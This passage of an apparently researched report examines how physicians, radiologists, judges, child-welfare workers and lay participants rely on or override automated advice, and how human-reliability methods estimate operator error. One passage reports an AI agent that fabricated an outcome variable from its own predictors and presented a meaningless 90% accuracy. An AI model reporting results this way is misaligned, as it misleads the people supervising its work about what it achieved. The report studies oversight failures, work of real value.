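A language model differs from the systems above because physicians can question it and must decide whether to consult it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial that gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group with only conventional resources. Access to a higher-scoring model made almost no difference to physicians' scores, so the main problem in that trial was under-reliance.

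*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested what happens when the model is wrong. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

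| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors did no harm there, the overall loss of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses implies a loss of about 29 points in the other three. On that assumption, physicians got about 38% of the flawed cases wrong, compared with 9.5% for the group with unaltered advice. With the adjusted difference, the 38% becomes 46%. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the rate among those who read the bad advice was probably higher.

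The course may have helped the physicians, but it evidently didn't fully protect them. Every participant had taken it, so the trial can't measure its effect. Skitka's students followed fewer false instructions after learning about automation bias, but still followed 43%.

Explanations are another possible safeguard, but the evidence on them is as mixed for clinicians as it is for lay participants. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which a deliberately biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a more recent study in which radiologists did best when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step. The researchers left in the mistakes GPT-4 made on its own. The two results may differ because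 the biased image classifier's explanation only shows which parts of the image it used, while written reasoning contains claims that a radiologist can check against the scan.

### The right people with the wrong task

Recruiting professionals does not guarantee a result that will hold at work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) revisited an earlier experiment with fraud analysts on explanations of an AI's fraud warnings for online purchases. They removed simplifications that had made the task unlike the analysts' real work and reached a drastically different conclusion. They found no evidence that any of the three kinds of explanation tested improved the analysts' decisions.

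Simplifying an experiment by treating all errors as equally costly can make its results misleading. Suppose an analyst reviews ten fraudulent purchases, nine worth $20 and one worth $2,000, and misses only the largest. The analyst has caught 90% of the frauds, but the one missed accounts for 92% of the money. A tool that helps with small frauds and distracts from large ones would look useful in an experiment that counts decisions, but the company using it would lose money.

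In radiology, too, an experiment that scores only ratings can miss much of the harm from wrong advice, because doctors must also decide what to do for the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested residents (doctors training as specialists) on breast images with wrong AI risk estimates. The estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their BI-RADS ratings. But in 19.4% of the cases in which residents chose the right rating, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the wrong estimate. The reverse, a wrong rating with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

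Experiments may also take away information that professionals use. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made better diagnoses when they had the patient's history, which the AI lacked. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give lay participants a similar advantage by leaving a fact out of the input to their income classifier, with little success. A study that shows radiologists only the image removes an advantage they have at work, so it may overstate how often they would miss the AI's errors there.

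Time limits can distort the task too. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists use an AI agent to build a model that would predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent fabricated that outcome from the same variables it then used to predict it, so the accuracy of about 90% it reported was meaningless.

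Eleven of the 20 participants handed in work with this flaw. Five had no trained model to show, so the rate among those who finished one was 11 of 15, or 73%. People with more data-science expertise checked the agent's work more critically and completed less of the task. Participants had 30 minutes for the exercise, whereas the company that devised it gave job applicants several days. The 73% therefore applies to professionals of mixed expertise working in a hurry, as sometimes happens at work, and is not a general rate for experts who supervise an agent.

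### What the pooled results say about participants

Meta-analyses combine many experiments, so they might show whether professionals and lay people differ across the whole literature. The best known, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 370 results from 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

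On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The type of participant made no significant difference. On the second measure, the estimate was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. It was −0.29 for crowdworkers and −0.14 for everyone else, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some expert and non-expert entries in the supplementary table seem to be swapped, but this hardly matters because the two estimates are identical. The intervals are wide enough to allow a true difference of about a third of a standard deviation between experts and non-experts.

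The results did depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at deciding when to overrule it. If so, expertise helps to the extent that it makes a person better than the AI at that particular task, which a job title doesn't reliably indicate. The prostate radiologists, for example, were specialists, but the AI was still more accurate.

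The same researchers have since published a successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find the papers, extract the data and update the results. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first analysis. In October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same, with *g* = 0.53 for people with AI compared with people alone, and −0.35 compared with the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the results could be used for the second figure, because most experiments on generative AI don't test the AI alone.

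This time, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (*p* < 0.001). Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as descriptive because they tested many overlapping factors one at a time. Crowdworkers and professionals may have had different tasks or AI systems, which could explain the difference.

Neither analysis can provide an over-reliance rate, because both pool overall performance, which combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Overall performance can hide large differences between groups. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right rating when the AI was wrong. Yet if the AI had been wrong 1% of the time, the two groups would have scored about 82% and 79% overall.

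### Comparing one study of lay people with another of professionals

It is tempting to line up the professional rates and compare them with the lay ones, which ranged from 6% to 74%.

| Source | Situation | Wrong after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Radiologists whose first reading was right | 11% |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | Physicians who could consult ChatGPT | About 38% |
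| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists, chest X-rays | About 50% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 55% |
| Chen and colleagues | Radiologists, all wrong advice | 65% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 80% |

The ranges overlap almost completely. This does not show that professionals are as easy to mislead as lay people, because no lay person in these studies read a mammogram and no radiologist judged a hotel review. Let *L* and *P* stand for lay people and professionals, and *e* and *h* for an easy task and a hard one. The effect of being a professional is the difference between *P* and *L* on the same task. Comparing lay people on hotel reviews with radiologists on mammograms measures *Ph* − *Le*, which equals:

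(*Ph* − *Lh*) + (*Lh* − *Le*)

The first bracket is the effect of the profession, and the second is the effect of the task. If professionals have half the error rate on a hard task, but that task doubles the error rate for everyone, the measured difference is zero. Larger samples do not separate the two effects, because each study covers only one combination of people and task.

The task can have a large effect on the result. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers that recruited from one online pool and set the AI's accuracy at 73% in every task. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. If the bird photographs had gone to ornithologists instead, the result would have looked like convincing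 evidence that expertise made the difference.

Comparisons within a study avoid much of this. Both groups in Gaube and colleagues' study saw the same X-rays, and the radiologists' error rate after wrong advice was 0.80 times that of the other physicians. Dividing the radiologists' 50% by the 74% for hotel reviews would give 0.67. The two ratios are close, but only the first is evidence about training in radiology.

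### AI errors, patients and sample sizes

The AI's advice was wrong in 25% of Gaube and colleagues' cases, 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set and half of the altered set in the Pakistani trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated and wrong so often. Errors this frequent probably make the results understate over-reliance at work, for the same reasons as in the lay experiments, including the prevalence effect.

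Using a real AI does not solve the problem if the cases are unusual. Chen and colleagues' model made its own mistakes, but its error rate was 31%, and it was tested only on patients who had had a biopsy. About 31% of those patients had significant cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a list with more cancers than usual may shift a radiologist's threshold for calling something suspicious without the radiologist noticing.

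No patient's treatment depended on these answers. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that an online task cannot fully capture the risk in a medical decision, and that participants may have read the X-rays less carefully than they would at work. The pressures of real work could raise or lower the error rate, and these experiments can't show which.

Samples of professionals are small because their time is expensive. The very experienced group in the mammogram study had five people and 60 readings with wrong advice. The eight prostate radiologists abandoned a right answer 11% of the time, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%, even if their readings were all independent.

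Small samples are a bigger problem when the true error rate is low. If nobody makes an error in *n* opportunities, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. The 22 physicians who received altered advice had 66 opportunities between them, so a perfect performance would have shown only that their error rate was below about 4.5%. Showing that it was below one in a thousand would take 3,000 pieces of wrong advice, or 250 radiologists with 12 each. If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, those radiologists would have to read 300,000 scans in total.

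## Records of professionals using deployed systems

US courts and child welfare agencies have used risk scores for years, and their records show what judges and caseworkers did after seeing one. Unlike in the experiments with radiologists, a person's liberty or a child's safety depended on each decision. The tools are simpler than current AI, since most are checklists or regressions based on facts such as age and past arrests. But as with current AI, the professional sees a recommendation and then makes the final decision.

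### Lay participants predicting defendants' behaviour

After an arrest, a US judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and whether to require money (cash bail) first. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers to make the prediction behind this decision. Each worker read 40 short profiles of real defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew the outcomes.

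Each prediction earned up to five cents, in proportion to 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. The average scores were:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 |
| Profile and risk score | 0.774 |
| Own prediction first, then risk score | 0.782 |
| Profile and risk score, with the outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 |
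| Risk score alone | 0.803 |

People were more accurate with the risk score than without it, but less accurate than the score alone. Neither result is impressive, because 32.3% of the defendants broke the terms of release, and a worker who answered 30% every time would have averaged 0.781. Revealing the outcomes made people less accurate because it led them to answer 0% or 100% more often.

People did not rely on the risk score more when it was more accurate in any of the five conditions that included one. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, they gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the score and 1 means adopting it. Asking people for their own prediction before they saw the score reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07. Some of that reduction may come from how Green and Chen measured the score's influence,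 because they used these participants' own first predictions as the baseline but used a group average for the others.

### Judges in Virginia and Kentucky

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for nonviolent offenders, with a recommendation that low scorers get an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just above and just below the cutoff, who should be nearly alike apart from the recommendation. Those who scored just low enough to get the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

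Judges still overrode 57% of recommendations for an alternative sentence and 27% of recommendations against one, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law review article that summarises the Virginia results. In an experiment with lay participants, this would look like heavy under-reliance on lenient advice.

But a judge can believe a prediction and still reject the recommendation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them high scores, whereas judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that following every recommendation would have raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual increase was 4 points. They found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use it less over time.

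Advice can change decisions even when it contains no new information. Judges in Kentucky already heard whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high when a state law in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom nothing had changed. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by roughly 15 percentage points, from a starting rate of about 32%.

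Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover. In simplified form, a judge releases a defendant without money bail when

*p* < *B* / *M*

where *p* is the chance that the defendant will break the terms of release, *B* is the expected cost to the judge of requiring bail, and *M* is the cost to the judge if a released defendant does break the terms. If *M* is five times *B*, the threshold is 20%. If the judge can say that the law recommended release, *M* might fall to three times *B*, which raises the threshold to 33%. A judge who puts the risk at 25% would then switch from bail to release without changing that estimate.

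One objection is that some judges may not have asked for the risk level until the law changed. Albright estimates that judges had consulted it in about 81% of cases before then. But leniency also rose by 14 to 15 points for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and the label "low risk" can hardly have given judges new information in those cases. It is harder to rule out that judges were obeying the legislature and would have paid less attention to the same recommendation from a software company.

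The Kentucky evidence supports the worry that accountability can push operators towards accepting advice. By contrast, the freelancers in Almog's study used an AI less when an evaluator could see them using it. The two groups may have acted differently because they expected to be blamed for different things. The freelancers feared looking dependent on the AI, while Kentucky judges had more to fear from releasing someone who then committed a crime.

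### Randomised trials in two states

Virginia and Kentucky changed their rules for whole classes of defendants, so researchers had to reconstruct a comparison afterwards. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that assigned the advice at random. Court staff calculated a recommendation for every case using the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the tool in Utah, with 9,855 cases.

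The researchers also knew the recommendations that were hidden from judges, so they could see how often judges followed the tool's advice without having seen it. The Dane County rates below come from the counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The Utah rates are calculated from the shares of cases in *Triage Score*.

| Court | Recommendation | Judge agreed, recommendation hidden | Judge agreed, recommendation shown |
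|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Release without cash bail | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah | Release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah | Anything stricter | 85% | 84% |

(*Triage Score* describes judges as imposing cash bail in 52.7% and 46.1% of cases "even when the PSA recommended ROR", meaning release. Those figures add up only as shares of all cases. Among cases with a release recommendation, the rates are about 80% and 72%.)

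Ordinary court records would contain only the last column. The Dane County judge agreed with 85% of release recommendations without seeing them and 89% when shown them, but an analyst who had only the second figure might suspect blind reliance. Overall, showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points in Dane County and about 6 in Utah, even though the Dane County judge was usually more lenient than the tool and the Utah judges were much harsher. The increase in agreement therefore transferred between these courts far better than the agreement rate did.

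Neither trial can give an over-reliance rate, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. If a judge requires bail, the records cannot show what the defendant would have done if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Experiments with laypeople avoid it if they use only cases with known outcomes, as Green and Chen's did.

Random assignment gets round part of the problem. Suppose a decision counts as an error if the judge releases someone without bail who then offends, or requires bail from someone who would not have offended. Let *N* be the unknown share of all defendants who would not offend if released without bail. The share who would not have offended but had to post bail is *N* minus the share who were released and did not offend. So:

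error rate = (released and offended) + *N* − (released and did not offend)

Apart from chance, *N* should be the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one group's error rate from the other's. Of the 943 defendants in Dane County whose recommendation was hidden, 211 were released without bail and arrested for a new crime, and 494 were released and not arrested. Of the 948 whose recommendation was shown, the counts were 202 and 503. The judge's error rate therefore fell by about 1.7 points. For missed court dates, the same calculation gives a rise of 0.8 points.

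Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. However, a simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the recommendations may still have helped to a useful degree. The researchers also found that following the tool alone would have produced more errors than leaving the judge to decide, the reverse of Green and Chen's result with lay participants. The judge had a police affidavit and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family, whereas Green and Chen's participants saw little beyond the facts already in the score.

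Giving one judge advice on only half the cases creates a further problem. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that people tend to keep to a consistent policy, so a judge may not switch habits from case to case. Such a trial may then fail to predict what the judge would do with advice on every case. Green and Chen's data suggest that people carry over what they learn from advice on earlier cases. Participants who predicted first and then saw the score made better first predictions (0.772) than people who never saw scores (0.750). If judges learn in the same way, advice on some cases also improves their decisions on the others, and the trials understate the tool's effect.

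### Race in the lay studies and the courts

Studies of laypeople have produced conflicting findings about race. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts Green and Chen's work with an earlier Mechanical Turk study, which found that a defendant's race did not affect people's predictions.

The Kentucky records show uneven use of recommendations in the same direction that Green and Chen found, but mostly for a different reason. The recommendation raised leniency by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, and the gap appeared among people with identical risk scores. But about three-quarters of the gap disappeared when Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the recommendation. Judges whose caseloads included more Black defendants responded less to it, whatever the defendant's race. An experiment that assigns every lay participant a random mix of defendants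 cannot produce this pattern.

Other court evidence on racial disparities is mixed. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect across Virginia, though disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. The Dane County trial found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. Tulane University describes another sentencing study, in which judges were more likely to reject a recommendation of probation for a low-risk offender if the offender was Black.

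The lay experiments give designers reason to check whether people apply a score unevenly. They are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect, which depended on the court and may also depend on the tool's history, as it seemed to for the Dutch civil servants surveyed after the benefits scandal.

### Wrong scores on a child protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives calls about possible child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing the workers a score from 1 to 20 based on county records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the screen labeled the investigation "mandatory", though a worker could decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

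Some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history, and nobody knew at the time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores that workers should have seen (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020), which let them study faulty advice that no researcher could ethically have introduced deliberately.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, and 57% of those that the correct score would not have marked. The 66% includes the wrongly marked cases, so the rate for correctly marked cases must have been higher. If one mark in five was wrong, for example, that rate was about 68%.

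Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Among cases that should have been mandatory, they investigated roughly the same share whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Dismissing such a case because of its low score would have been an omission error.

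De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The workers had learned the job before the tool existed. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which had the correct family history even when the score did not reflect it. The score also came without an explanation, and an explanation might have discouraged workers from looking at the records themselves.

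But people with access to better evidence don't always use it. Skitka's students often followed the aid's false instructions even though they could have checked their gauges. The call workers had to consult other sources to do their job, whereas the students could get through most of the session by obeying the aid. An analyst should therefore ask whether operators can see independent evidence and whether their work requires them to look at it.

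Whether someone can catch an error also depends on its type. Someone can find a missing criminal record by looking it up, but checking the county's records would not have revealed a wrong prediction that a model made from correct data.

The 57% should not be compared with over-reliance rates from experiments, for two reasons. First, "wrong" here means only that the display differed from the model's intended output. Most of the errors were small, and many wrongly marked families may have needed a visit. Second, workers investigated about 45% of all cases before the tool, so they would have investigated some of the 57% without the mark.

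Second, the recalculated scores may reflect later information. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that some inputs changed as a case developed, for instance when a different person was identified as the perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, workers would seem to have spotted an error that did not yet exist. They think such changes mattered less than the database fault. Even so, their data cannot give an exact count of errors, whereas an experiment with planted mistakes could.

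### Whether workers corrected the tool's disparities

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines what would have happened in Allegheny County if decisions had followed the algorithm's score alone. After the county supplied corrected data, the team repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

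| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The title's claim is based on the last two rows. The disparity in workers' decisions was 10.8 points smaller than the one the tool would have created, but it hardly changed when the tool arrived. The hypothetical rule would also have led to investigations of 58% of all children, more than workers investigated, and a higher overall rate allows a larger gap in percentage points. The relative disparity would still have been larger under the rule, with Black children investigated 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times under the workers' decisions.

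Part of the explanation is that workers focused on what was happening now. GroupLens's (2022) summary of the research quotes a worker who thought a prison term ten years earlier had no bearing on the present call, although the tool counted such records.

The accuracy comparison was much less stable. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. Field records are administrative files, and a change in how researchers clean them can reverse a result.

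### A trial that measured harm to children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoided some of these problems with a randomised trial in another US county. Teams of about five social workers discussed 4,681 reports of possible maltreatment. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. The study used hospital records to measure harm to every child, whether or not the team had sent an investigator.

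Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. Teams did not investigate more cases overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often. They shifted investigations towards children who were at greater risk of harm for reasons that the score only partly captured. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool saved teams from searching through a family's history and let them focus more on the current allegation.

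In the child protection trial, teams did better with the tool even though they did not follow it mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that forcing them to investigate high scorers would probably have made outcomes worse. An analyst relying on Green and Chen's experiment would have expected teams to benefit by following the tool closely, because people in that experiment were most accurate in the conditions where they copied the score most often. That result makes sense when people know little that the score leaves out. Low adherence to advice can therefore be a sign of distrust or of good use, and a record of agreements and overrides does not show which.

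The trial is of limited use to a safety analyst because it measured the benefit of having the tool but not how often teams accepted its errors. Group discussion may have been essential to that benefit, and Grimon and Mills stress that the workers had information the tool lacked. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the finding that teams with the tool investigated fewer low-scoring Black children needs more support.

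### Freedom to override

Whether operators override a tool can depend as much on their employer as on their training. Kentucky judges could reject a recommendation by giving a short reason such as "flight risk" over the phone, while Allegheny call workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that US immigration officers almost never overrode their tool's recommendations to detain someone, and suggests that they lacked the independence judges have. Judges and officers may both be able to recognise a bad recommendation, but recognising it doesn't prevent the error if they cannot reject it.

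Most experiments with lay participants let them override the advice with a click. An analyst who applies the results to a workplace with approval rules needs to estimate both the probability that an operator notices an error in the advice and the probability that the operator then overrides it. If operators notice 60% of errors but override only half of those they notice, 70% of the errors go uncorrected. Better training could raise the first probability without changing the second.

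These probabilities can also change while a system is in use, as the declining use of scores in Virginia suggests. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's first users already knew how to judge a call without a score, and ask whether staff hired later would be as good at noticing a wrong score. The records they analysed end in December 2017, sixteen months after the tool came into use, so the records mostly cover people who had learned the work without it.

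## Estimating operator error from lay data

An analyst assessing a new AI aid will often have results from a lay experiment and some figures for how often operators err without the aid, but no record of how often they accept its mistakes. A statistician would try to re-weight the experimental data so that the participants and cases resemble those in the workplace. A human reliability analyst would derive a multiplier from the experiment and apply it to an error rate from the operators' own industry. Both estimates depend heavily on assumptions that cannot be tested with lay data.

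### Re-weighting the study

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to apply causal effects from an experiment to a new population in which researchers can only observe. In the simplest case, the calculation is a weighted average:

target rate = *r*₁*s*₁ + *r*₂*s*₂ + …

Each *r* is the study's error rate for one type of person and case, and each *s* is that type's share of the target. Suppose lay participants accept 30% of wrong advice on easy cases and 70% on hard ones, and half the study's cases are hard. The study's overall error rate is then 50%. If 10% of the operators' cases are hard, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70%, or 34%.

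This is correct only if the types capture every difference between the two settings that affects how people respond to wrong advice. In Pearl and Bareinboim's method, researchers mark those differences on a causal graph called a "selection diagram". *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) shows how to decide from such a diagram whether a result can transfer and, if so, how to derive the formula. The algorithm cannot detect a difference that the researcher left out of the diagram.

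The method cannot adjust for training that no participant has. If every operator has a licence and no participant does, the formula gives 100% of the weight to the study's error rate for licensed people, which is undefined because the study included none. All the data the study collected get zero weight, and recruiting another thousand people from the same online pool would not help.

An analyst can avoid the problem by leaving training out of the types. The formula then gives 34% again, but this assumes that a licence makes no difference once cases are equally hard. That assumption would have been about right for the passport review officers, who did no better than untrained people, but wrong for the facial examiners.

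It may be better to define the types by whether the person's own first judgement was right. Sequential experiments record this, and lay participants fall into both groups. This definition also fits Berger and colleagues' finding that better performers were no better at telling good advice from bad.

The prostate radiologists provide a test. When the AI was wrong, their first reading was right 39% of the time. Take the 20% rate at which people in Berger and colleagues' datasets abandoned a right answer, and assume that nobody corrects a mistake the AI shares:

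0.39 × 20% + 0.61 × 100% = 69%

The radiologists' actual rate was 65%. However, most of the calculated 69% comes from the radiologists' own first readings. To repeat the calculation, an analyst would have to recruit operators and collect their unaided judgements on the cases the AI gets wrong.

The same calculation fails for the aneurysm readers because it does not account for how experience changed their response to the advice. It predicts that all three experience groups would err about 50% of the time after a false alarm, but the inexperienced readers erred 77% of the time and the most experienced readers 37%.

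### How the NRC turns studies into multipliers

The NRC's approach does not require the study to include operators. Its database, IDHEAS-DATA, supplies numbers for IDHEAS-ECA, the method for event and condition assessment that the NRC published in final form in October 2022. Xing and colleagues describe how staff add a study to the database:

1. They work out what the participants had to do and under what conditions.
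2. They assign the errors to one or more of five failure modes: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and coordination between teams.
3. They match the conditions to the 20 performance-influencing factors.
4. They record the error rates, along with any doubts about the source or the matching.

For most factors, the result is a multiplier, *w*, the error rate with the factor divided by the rate without it.

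In one experiment, people carried out a computer procedure they had learned. They lost their place 2% of the time without interruption, 4% after an interruption of about 3 seconds and 14% after one of 22 seconds. The multipliers are therefore 2 for the shorter interruption and 7 for the longer one. Interruptions did not change how often people chose the correct step but carried it out wrongly, so the multiplier for that kind of error is 1.

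Three factors work differently because Xing and colleagues consider each of them capable of moving an error rate from near zero to near one. These are the reliability of information, familiarity with the scenario and the complexity of the task. Each has its own error probability, and together they set the base:

*P*(base) = 1 − (1 − *P*(information))(1 − *P*(familiarity))(1 − *P*(complexity))

The other 17 factors then raise the base:

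*P*(failure mode) = *P*(base) × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …] × *C* / *R*

*C* adjusts for factors that interact, and *R* accounts for the chance that someone corrects the error. Both are 1 unless there is evidence for another value. With a base of 1% and multipliers of 2 and 7, the formula gives 1% × (1 + 1 + 6), or 8%. Most older methods would multiply the base by both multipliers and get 14%.

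Finally, the method allows for running out of time. If *P*(t) is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available, and *P*(c) is the combined probability of all the failure modes:

*P*(total) = 1 − (1 − *P*(c))(1 − *P*(t))

An 8% chance of error and a 5% chance of running out of time, *P*(t), give a total of 12.6%. A lay experiment without a deadline provides no estimate of *P*(t), but in an emergency an operator may not have time to check an AI's advice.

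### Choosing the failure mode

Much of the difficulty is deciding what kind of error a study measured. *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) describes an experiment in which pilots watched for signs of icing, either as their only task or while also handling messages from air traffic control. The second task raised missed changes from 5% to 20% (a factor of 4), missed cues from 2.8% to 21% (a factor of 7.5) and wrong diagnoses from 1% to 37% (a factor of 37). An analyst who applied the multiplier for missed changes to wrong diagnoses would underestimate their rate by a factor of about nine, even if the operators and the second task matched those in the study.

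Accepting wrong AI advice could belong to several failure modes. The operator's error is one of detection if the AI fails to flag a leak, understanding if it blames the wrong pump, and decisionmaking if it recommends the wrong procedure. Liao, Groth and Adams, in *Challenges in leveraging existing human performance data*, used an earlier version of the method that had 14 failure modes for control-room crews. The NRC's general methodology describes 68 at its most detailed level. In *Comments on RIL-2020-02*, a review of an early version of IDHEAS-ECA, Stetkar (2020) calls the reduction to five failure modes "a very significant simplification" and doubts that it supports a comprehensive evaluation of how people think through a task.

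When a study mixes two failure modes, Xing and colleagues split its error rate equally between them unless the source suggests otherwise. This makes little difference at low rates. Splitting 2% gives 1% for each mode, and the method's rule for combining probabilities returns 1.99%. But over-reliance rates are often high, and a rate of 74% becomes 37% for each mode, which recombines to only 60%.

Experienced analysts can also overlook a main cause of operator error. In an international test of these methods, licensed crews faced a loss of cooling water in a simulator. They were supposed to start emergency cooling when the water level in two steam generators fell below 12%, but two of the three level indicators had stuck at 14% and 16%. Seven of the ten crews failed to start the cooling in time. Fourteen teams of analysts had studied the scenario and procedures, but most did not identify the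 masked water level as a main cause of failure, and they predicted much lower error rates. According to the Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* (2026), such methods can seem straightforward but take significant expertise to apply credibly.

### Whether laboratory results agree with simulators

Xing and colleagues report that results from controlled laboratory experiments are consistent with those from complex nuclear simulations. Their examples support only the weaker claim that the same conditions make errors more likely in both settings. For instance, people miss more signals in both experiments and control-room simulators when more signals compete for their attention. But the error rates for this factor ranged from 0.2% to 5.1% in nuclear operators' simulator training and from 0.01% to 25% in a study of military professionals, so the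 examples don't show that the size of the effect is consistent. The Idaho experiments with students and operators also give reason to doubt that it is, because the conversion factor between two simulators varied about sixtyfold from task to task, even for operators alone.

Agreement among the final values would also be weak evidence. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra explain in *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA* that staff anchored the values on nuclear operating data where they could and adjusted them using other sources, with some interpolation and engineering judgement. A laboratory result that disagreed with the operating data would have had limited influence on the final value.

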